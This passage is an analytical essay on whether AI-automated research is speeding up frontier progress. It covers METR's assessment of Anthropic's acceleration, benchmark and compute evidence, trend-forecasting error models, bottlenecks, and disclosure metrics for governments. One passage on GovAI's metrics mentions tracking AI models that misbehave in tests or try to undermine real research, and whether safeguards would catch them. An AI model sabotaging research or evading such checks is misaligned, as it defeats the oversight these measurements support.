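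Public data can therefore rule out a long and deep stall in the two years since reasoning models appeared, but not stalls of a few months. The only slow period long enough to stand out lasted around 15 months, from March 2023 to mid-2024, when growth was about a quarter of its average since GPT-4. A burst of about six months followed. AI agents could do very little research at the time, so a bottleneck in automated research can't have caused the slowdown.

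## Is automated research now speeding up or running into limits?

By the autumn of 2026, AI was doing much more of the work at the leading companies, so a change of pace there is better evidence about automated research. METR staff spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic, trying to measure how much AI speeds up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

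METR had unusually good access to information about Anthropic. This included scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents, according to thezvi, who quotes the report at length. METR also interviewed about 15 staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the work. But as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR did not try out the unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

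Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can therefore check only part of the case for a doubling.

### What the benchmark scores show

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic gained about as much in the past year as in the two years before, according to the report as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

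The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. If the hardest tasks are much harder than the rest, the recent models that solve them have made more progress. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

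The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of its speed-up isn't real, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison less informative.

Much of the answer depends on three Anthropic models that the public has never used, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. These models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump, but they may add less evidence than three new models normally would. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models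 and score within 1.7 points of them, and inferred that they are versions of the same pretrained models.

dprkay also fitted different lines to METR's graph. The data match a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, Anthropic had a short burst and a moderate lasting acceleration, and combining the two makes the lasting part look larger.

### Was Anthropic recovering from a stall?

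METR also suggests that the acceleration may be smaller than it looks because Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If researchers' ideas from those years took effect late, some of the progress after October 2025 should be credited to that earlier period.

dprkay puts the recent trend in METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. The table shows how the speed-up would shrink if a stall had delayed some points that Anthropic then gained in the following year.

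| Points delayed by a stall | Normal pace before October 2025 | Normal pace afterwards | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.3 a year | 29 a year | 1.9× |
| 3 | 17.2 a year | 26 a year | 1.5× |
| 8.4 | 20.6 a year | 20.6 a year | none |

A delay of 3 points is realistic. In the public record, Anthropic's best score rose by 9 points a year for the seven months up to September 2025, compared with 15 in the year before, which left it about 3.5 points lower than the earlier pace would have. To explain the whole speed-up, a stall would have had to delay more than 8 points, or about five months of progress. Recovery could account for a good part of the measured acceleration, but probably not all of it.

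### Did Anthropic simply use more compute?

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. That compute could still have contributed to progress by continuing to grow as it had before.

METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many parts of the process, and compute growth fast enough to explain the scores would have been hard to miss. The index rose by about 14 points a year more than before. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 2.7 times as much training compute adds about 6.5 ECI points. If AECI points are comparable, compute would have needed to grow about 27-fold a year, instead of, say, 3.3-fold, to supply the extra points.

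This counts against Todd's view in the spring that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Mythos. The increase could still explain Mythos itself, but not a faster pace over the whole year.

However, training compute is only one of the things a company can spend money on. The finding doesn't rule out that Anthropic hired more researchers or gave them more compute for experiments.

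### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about the cause. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

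Together, METR's two estimates imply that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives about 1.67.

That is more than most people expected. AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to have this effect, according to Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which allows for research also needing compute. Estimates of the productivity gain from the spring were between 1.5 and 2.5 times. In April, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that a fourfold gain was very unlikely and that believing in one would radically shorten his timelines. Either AI became much more useful to researchers between spring and autumn, METR's figures are too high, or the rule of thumb gives too little weight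 to researchers' work.

Anthropic's staff would choose the first explanation. In informal Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to the Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up a researcher doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. Even if the answers were right, a 12-fold gain in productivity would make progress about 2.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule.

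### Did Anthropic say the same thing?

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

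METR's claim that Anthropic's pace doubled and Anthropic's denial of a doubling can both be true, because they use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace before October 2025, whatever the cause of the change. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI. METR's own estimates for that comparison give a ratio of 1.67, which is also less than a doubling.

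The disagreement is about what the public report would have led readers to believe. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". "Not yet 2" is an odd description of an estimate just under 2 with uncertainty extending well above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

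A similar dispute arose earlier, in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. This was partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and overlooked how much AI might speed up research before taking it over completely.

Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn. thezvi cites at least 1.5 from the Claude Opus 5.5 documentation, about six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 from the Haiku 5.5 documentation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer unreleased models. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 therefore doesn't mean research sped up by that much in a few weeks.

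The figures in circulation compare quite different things:

| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 12× | Staff's own guess at their productivity with the best internal model and without AI |
| 8× | Lines of code merged per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 and before coding agents |
| 1.9× | Growth of Anthropic's index scores after and before October 2025 |
| 1.67× | Anthropic's overall pace with AI and without it, as implied by METR's estimates |
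| 1.4× | Growth of index scores after and before October 2025, including all developers' models |

A 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a 1.9-fold gain for the company if a bottleneck holds up most of the extra work. The 1.4-fold figure is harder to reconcile with a doubling at the frontier. Epoch AI's public record shows no new acceleration in 2026, which is what we would expect if Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors.

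### Are there bottlenecks ahead?

METR considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

But METR is not confident about this. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it says it may be missing important ones. thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot check which obstacles METR considered or why it dismissed them.

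The finding is also compatible with further stalls. A shortage that halved growth for three months and then ended would not prevent progress over the year. And if AI progress comes in bursts, researchers would see few obstacles during one, because the next bottleneck matters only once the work reaches it.

Judgement could be such a bottleneck. METR was told that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If AI keeps taking over the rest of the work, those contributions will be a growing share of what limits progress.

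METR's initial skepticism makes its conclusion somewhat more convincing. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising. Research gets harder and depends on growing compute, so a faster pace would probably require other inputs to grow remarkably fast. METR's staff changed their minds after seeing internal data, although they still disagree about how to interpret it.

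### How much research can AI do alone?

Anthropic's own figures suggest AI is quickly taking over technical work. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These figures are unaudited, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. The second test also gives AI agents a clear score to improve, which suits them unusually well.

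Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude leads. In a post quoted by thezvi, Todd extrapolated the company's data and projected that Claude would be leading its internal research by mid-2027. But the share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of its effect on speed. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to 1.33-fold. On the other hand, the share leaves out the help that AI gives on projects led by people.

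OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, and it says it is making strong progress. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has also published how often AI succeeds at its researchers' real tasks, broken down by task length. Google DeepMind has since released similar data for one period.

Naam uses these data to make the sceptics' most concrete case. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark scores would predict the same success rate on tasks of roughly nine hours at OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours at Google (41 times as long).

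Part of that gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, while OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own work. An expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to factors of about 3.3 and 4.1, or around two doublings of the time horizon. If horizons double every four months, AI would close the remaining gaps in about eight months.

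Real tasks can also be unclear or impossible. If 15% of the tasks that researchers hand over can't be done, an AI system that completes 90% of the rest succeeds 76.5% of the time overall, which is below the 80% mark. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such tasks and for faulty tools. He says the remaining uncertainty does not change his conclusions much.

AI with a short horizon can still speed up the researchers it assists a lot. Suppose a task takes a researcher an hour. With AI, she spends 15 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and does the task herself if the AI fails. If the AI succeeds half the time, the task takes her 45 minutes on average, so she works 1.33 times as fast, or 2.2 times as fast if it succeeds 80% of the time. Naam's figures show that AI is far from replacing researchers, while METR's estimate is for researchers who use AI all day.

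Naam claims that the tasks AI can do at OpenAI are getting longer much more slowly than benchmarks predict. That claim is harder to reconcile with METR's estimate. METR shares some of his concern, warning that AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers and so could overstate the acceleration. But it adds that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

The two examined different companies. Naam used little if any data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. AI may therefore have sped up research more at Anthropic than at OpenAI. By Naam's figures, OpenAI runs only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher as it did before, which suggests a modest effect there. If experiments set the pace of research, progress could speed up by no more than that factor unless each experiment also became more informative.

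### Is faster progress just more expensive progress?

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that a faster rise in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

Progress can speed up and become more expensive at the same time. Suppose a company triples its annual research spending and gains 29 index points that year, up from 15 the year before. Its progress has almost doubled, but each point costs 55% more.

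A rise in the research effort needed per point doesn't by itself mean that research has reached a limit, because that effort was already rising. If research effort has to triple every year to keep progress steady, as in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, each point takes three times as much effort as it did the year before. By that standard, the company in the example did unusually well. Imas and Garicano's argument therefore depends on inputs having grown faster than they used to.

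It matters which explanation is right, because a burst from a single increase in inputs fades, like the burst after a bottleneck clears. If a company that normally triples its research effort every year also doubles it once, with no feedback from better AI, its algorithmic efficiency at first grows twice as fast as normal but only 1.2 times as fast a year later. To sustain the faster pace, the company would have to more than triple its effort every year.

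Anthropic's acceleration had lasted a year by the time METR finished its work, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. A single round of hiring is therefore an unlikely explanation, but inputs that kept growing faster throughout the year could still explain the acceleration.

Some of the disagreement may be about labels. When a company pays to run thousands of AI agents, an economist can count the bill as research spending, while METR can count the progress from the same work as AI's contribution. But if most of the extra progress came from hiring people and running more experiments, METR's 80% estimate for AI's contribution would be wrong.

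METR was in a good position to compare these explanations because it had access to Anthropic's headcounts and its spending on AI agents. Outsiders would need the same figures for each month, along with the scores of the company's models. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. He also defended withholding details of what drives the speed-up, since they could show competitors how to go faster. Anthropic's report may therefore confirm that progress has accelerated without showing how much of that AI caused.

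## How would bursts and stalls affect forecasts?

The simplest long-range forecast of AI progress assumes that progress will continue at its past average pace. The forecast's likely error depends on how uneven progress is and how many years of data the forecaster has.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested such forecasts on the falling costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Every year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the shocks add up over time. If a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m years, the error t years ahead has this variance:

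error variance = K² · (t + t²/m)

K² is the variance of the yearly shocks. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which recurs in every year of the forecast. The second term is larger than the first once the forecast covers more years than the data.

The same formula works for the ECI without taking logarithms, because steady growth is already a straight line on that scale. If yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure), the standard deviation of the forecast error would be:

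| Years ahead | With 3 years of data | With 12 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 points | 5.2 points |
| 3 | 12.2 points | 9.7 points |
| 6 | 21.2 points | 15.0 points |

The ECI record since GPT-4 covers about three and a half years, so AI forecasters are much closer to the first of these cases.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond went back to each past date they could, estimated the drift from the latest five yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They compared 6,391 such forecasts with what actually happened. Errors grew with time roughly as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gives. Farmer and Lafond could explain the difference by letting each shock carry over into the next year:

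yearly change = drift + new shock + 0.63 × last year's shock

Under this equation, the changes in neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.45, so one fast year tends to follow another. Ordinary technologies may therefore have mild bursts and stalls too. But part of the correlation could be an artefact, because many of the costs are yearly averages, and averaging alone can make neighbouring changes look related.

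Several technologies also had clear breaks in their trends. Farmer and Lafond didn't model these breaks but left them in the test, and concluded that they weren't large or common enough to make trend forecasts useless. Forecasts improved with more years of data, up to at least 16 years. Few records were long enough to test beyond that. If the underlying pace had kept changing, old data would probably have made the forecasts worse.

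Their results also bear on whether a technology recovers the progress lost in a bad year. In one model they considered, cost soon returns to a fixed trend line, whereas in the random walk the loss is permanent. The random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods, which is a reason not to assume that every stall will be followed by a burst that makes up for it. But most of the records cover only 15 or 20 years, too few to test directly which model is right.

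AI may be harder to forecast than most of these technologies because it is improving quickly, and the faster a technology improved, the more its pace tended to vary. AI also has a growing role in the research that improves it, while none of the 53 technologies did much of the research that improved them. If that role keeps changing the drift, forecast errors could grow faster than the formula implies.

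A forecaster could try to avoid this by tracking effort instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares ordinary trend forecasts with Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. When one method was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. This is to be expected if production grew at a steady rate, since the two methods then make nearly the same forecast. Likewise, forecasting AI from compute instead of the calendar should make little difference while compute grows steadily, but it could help a lot in a compute shortage.

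### Short swings average out

How long the phases last can matter more than how much the pace varies. Suppose growth switches at random between 5 and 25 ECI points a year, with an average of 15. If a phase is equally likely to end at any moment, and L is its average length in years, growth over T years has this variance:

variance = 2 · 10² · [cT − c² · (1 − e^(−T/c))], with c = L/2

The 10 is the distance of each pace from the average. Over three years, the average gain is 45 points in every case, but the uncertainty differs greatly:

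| Average length of a phase | Standard deviation after three years | In years of average progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.5 points | 0.6 |
| 1 year | 16 points | 1.1 |
| 3 years | 23 points | 1.5 |

A three-year period contains about a dozen three-month phases, and the fast and slow ones largely cancel out. If phases last three years on average, a single one may fill most of the period.

Bursts and stalls would be easier to forecast if their lengths were regular. If each lasted exactly a year, growth over any two years would always be 30 points. Real stalls are probably somewhere between regular and unpredictable, since nobody knows when a research problem will be solved, but a company usually has some idea of when its power station will open.

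The record of AI progress is too short to show how long fast and slow phases typically last. The slow period after GPT-4 and the burst that followed are only two phases, and both came before AI did much AI research.

Forecasters often estimate when AI will reach a certain level. At 15 points a year, a gain of 45 points takes three years. An unbroken burst would shorten this to 1.8 years, and an unbroken stall would lengthen it to nine. The range of plausible dates should therefore extend further late than early, even if bursts and stalls are equally likely.

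### Extending the wrong pace

A forecaster who knows that AI is currently in a burst should expect somewhat more than average growth, but less than a continuation of the burst. In the same example, the best estimates for the next three years are:

| Average length of a phase | Starting in a burst | Starting in a stall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46 points | 44 points |
| 1 year | 50 points | 40 points |
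| 3 years | 58 points | 32 points |

A forecast that extends the current pace would be 75 points if made during a burst and 15 if made during a stall. Both are far off, even if phases last three years on average.

Forecasts based on the public ECI record would have contained errors of this kind. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5.

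| Date of forecast | Pace extended | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Since GPT-4 | 136 | 27 too low |
| December 2024 | Since June 2024 | 181 | 19 too high |
| December 2024 | Since GPT-4 | 157 | 6 too low |
| August 2025 | Since GPT-4 | 158 | 4 too low |

In December 2024, using the longer record would have cut the error by about two thirds. It would not have helped in June 2024, because the whole record since GPT-4 was then a single slow period. Forecasting from these dates is unusually hard because they fall where the pace changed.

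### What forecasters expected from automated research

People can use information that a trend line leaves out, but they also make mistakes. Farmer and Lafond point out that expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) describes a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have done exceptionally well at forecasting general questions, estimated the chance that the pace of AI progress would triple, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

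The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, and that improvements made after pretraining were the most likely to speed up.

A temporary burst could meet this definition. A year at five times the old pace followed by a year at the old pace averages out to three times the old pace. Six months at five times the old pace would not be enough, because the two-year average would be only twice the old pace. So it is unclear from the forecasts whether people expected a lasting acceleration or a burst followed by a stall.

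METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI reached certain milestones. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would hardly change, at 20.5%. Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, and many already expected that by 2027.

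It is too early to say who was right, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 can start as late as January 2027. METR later estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which is well short of a tripling. If the whole frontier had doubled its pace for the year from October 2025, it would have to run at four times the old pace the next year for the two-year average to be triple the old pace. This comparison is rough because the survey and the Anthropic study use different measures and baselines.

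The survey had 18 participants, so it is also weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed. METR warns that some of the medians are fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

### Telling a stall from a plateau

A forecaster in the middle of a slowdown has to judge whether it will end. Waiting provides some evidence, but only slowly. Suppose that at the start there is a 20% chance of a plateau, and that a stall could end at any time. If the slowdown continues, the chance that it is a plateau rises as follows:

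| Time since the slowdown began | If stalls last one year on average | If stalls last three years on average |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 year | 40% | 26% |
| 2 years | 65% | 33% |
| 3 years | 83% | 40% |

If stalls tend to be long, a stall would still be more likely than a plateau even after three years without progress. Knowing the cause of the slowdown would be more useful than knowing its length. A shortage of electricity should end when a new power station opens, but it may be impossible to predict when researchers will find a replacement for a method that has stopped improving.

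*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes 14 metrics for tracking automated research and how well people can oversee it. Most of these metrics could also help diagnose stalls, though they weren't designed for that.

| Metric | What it could reveal during a slowdown |
|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI is learning the steps that people still do |
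| Scores of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Where people still improve on AI's work |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Whether methods are still improving |
| Staff surveys on AI's usefulness | Which kinds of work AI speeds up |
| AI's role in major decisions | Whether AI is taking over judgement as well as coding |
| How researchers spend their time | Which step now takes up most of their day |
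| Defects in AI's work | Whether checking is falling behind |
| Number of researchers and differences in their performance | Whether people are still scarce |
| Compute by type of use | Whether companies need more for experiments, training or AI agents |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are taking over from people |
| What AI may do without approval | Whether company rules are holding it back |

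The other three metrics measure how often a model misbehaves in tests, how often it tries to undermine real research, and whether a company's safeguards would catch it. Bad results could give early warning of a deliberate pause like those of 2026.

Several of these measures are easy to misread. If reaching a fixed score takes less and less compute, methods are improving, but the best possible result may have stopped improving. Chan and colleagues give the example of a benchmark on which reaching 50% takes less compute every year while the top score remains at 75%, which would be a warning sign of a plateau.

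Headcount is ambiguous too. Companies may eventually need fewer researchers, but until automation is complete, people can become more valuable because they do the steps that AI can't. More hiring during a stall might therefore mean that human work has become the bottleneck.

Records of how researchers spend their time could show bottlenecks more directly. If researchers went from spending 20% of their time checking AI's work to spending 50%, checking would be a likely bottleneck. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking time with software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen. This would raise privacy concerns and miss the time people spend thinking away from their desks.

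Even good measures may give little notice that a stall is about to end. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could do most of the research while one human step still limited the overall pace. Automating that step would barely change the measured level of automation but could greatly speed up progress. If AI's work took almost no time, going from 90% to 99% automation would raise the speed of research from about ten times the original to about a hundred times.

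### What companies could disclose

Outsiders can't calculate most of these metrics without the companies' help. Cunningham and colleagues have a list of data that they would like companies to publish, and single out three things:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company;
- how companies divide research spending among people, data, compute for experiments, and running AI for research;
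- how much AI contributes, for instance the share of technical advances it produces.

The first two would help show whether research is yielding less progress per unit of effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort by averaging the logarithmic growth rates of the inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. Suppose that in one year the number of researchers doubles, compute for experiments grows 3.3-fold, and compute for running AI researchers grows tenfold. If these inputs account for 30%, 60% and 10% of spending, research effort grows 3.2-fold. If they account for 20%, 40% and 40%, it grows 4.7-fold.

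If algorithmic efficiency triples in the same year, the return to research (the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in effort) is 0.95 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. Without knowing the spending shares, no one could tell a nearly normal year from one in which research had become much less productive. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend running AI for research.

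Forecasters could use these figures to distinguish between two causes of a slowdown. If research effort is growing more slowly than before, the likely cause is a shortage of inputs, and progress should recover once they arrive. If effort is growing as usual but efficiency isn't, research has become harder, and that could last. A few slow months wouldn't be enough to tell which it is, because the return to research can dip temporarily when an obstacle appears.

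Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to measure algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would help when a compute shortage hides progress. If the gains from new methods grow with the size of the test model, a company can expect a burst when it gets the compute to use them fully, but if the gains shrink with scale, more compute may do little.

### Spending that moves between inputs

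A shift in spending can reveal a new bottleneck before capability changes. Imagine a company that spends equally on AI researchers and on compute for experiments. AI researchers then become ten times cheaper for the same work. How the company divides its budget will depend on how well one can replace the other:

| Elasticity of substitution | Share of spending on AI researchers afterwards |
|---|---|
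| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 91% |

Suppose AI labour gets cheaper. If AI labour and experiments are complements, a company soon has all the AI researchers it can use and moves money to experiments. If they are substitutes, it buys far more AI labour and relies less on experiments. A fall in AI labour's share of spending would therefore suggest that experiments have become the bottleneck.

If a company spends its money in the best way, its spending shares also show how much it would gain from more of each input. When AI labour's share is 24%, 1% more AI labour would raise research output by 0.24%, and 1% more experiments would raise it by 0.76%. Companies can misjudge what they need, but Cunningham and colleagues say the shares still show what the companies believe they need.

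The share of research compute that OpenAI uses for internal coding grew a hundredfold, but this increase is hard to interpret. The share must have started at 1% or less, but it could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would mean very different things for research. The increase might also reflect AI's ability to do new tasks, rather than its lower price.

Other changes in spending are just as ambiguous. Chan and colleagues note that compute's share of the research budget can rise because AI is replacing people, training runs are getting bigger, or chips have become more expensive. Combining spending data with researchers' time records and the length of the queue for experiments would make the cause clearer.

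### How much warning would governments get?

An uneven pace of progress is especially awkward for governments, which need time to pass laws and prepare. Suppose a government sets a warning threshold 20 ECI points below a dangerous level of capability, and learns of each company's progress four months late.

| Pace after the alarm level | Time until the dangerous level | Warning the government gets |
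|---|---|---|
| 5 points a year | 48 months | 44 months |
| 15 points a year | 16 months | 12 months |
| 25 points a year | 9.6 months | 5.6 months |

Guaranteeing a year's warning even in a burst would require setting the alarm about 33 points below the dangerous level. In a long stall, that alarm would go off more than six years early, and people might stop taking it seriously just before progress picked up again.

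Alarms that measure the pace of progress have a similar problem. According to Chan and colleagues, one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy is making two years' worth of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. If progress suddenly rose to three times that pace, the average over the previous 12 months would take six months to double. In those six months, the company would have made 18 months' worth of progress at the old pace. A shorter measuring period would reveal the burst sooner but produce more false alarms.

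Toner and colleagues warn that a large acceleration could happen in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems were put to use. Faster research could also widen the gap between companies' internal models and the ones the public can use. The delay in the example would then be longest during a burst, when it would do governments the most harm.

Their report adds that better data might not settle the argument. People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can interpret the same evidence differently. If automation rose without faster progress, for example, those who expect a plateau might see proof of a lasting bottleneck, while the others might see the last stage before a burst.

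Participants in METR's survey also disagreed about how a burst would affect the world. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling of global energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when participants assumed that the pace of AI progress had tripled. Governments could therefore have good notice of a burst and still get conflicting advice about how much to prepare.

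Toner and colleagues nevertheless want governments to have better information. When they wrote in January 2026, outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release, and the new transparency laws did not focus on automated research. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with AI's role in major decisions, attempts by AI to undermine research, how compute is used, and compute's share of research spending. Companies that fear regulation might understate how much research they have automated, so independent organisations would need to check the figures.

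During a stall, governments would also need to know what companies were accumulating. A company with a year's supply of chips waiting for electricity, or a long list of methods that had worked in increasingly large tests, could speed up within months of getting what it lacked. A burst would be much less likely at a company whose chips were already running and whose researchers had no promising methods left to try.
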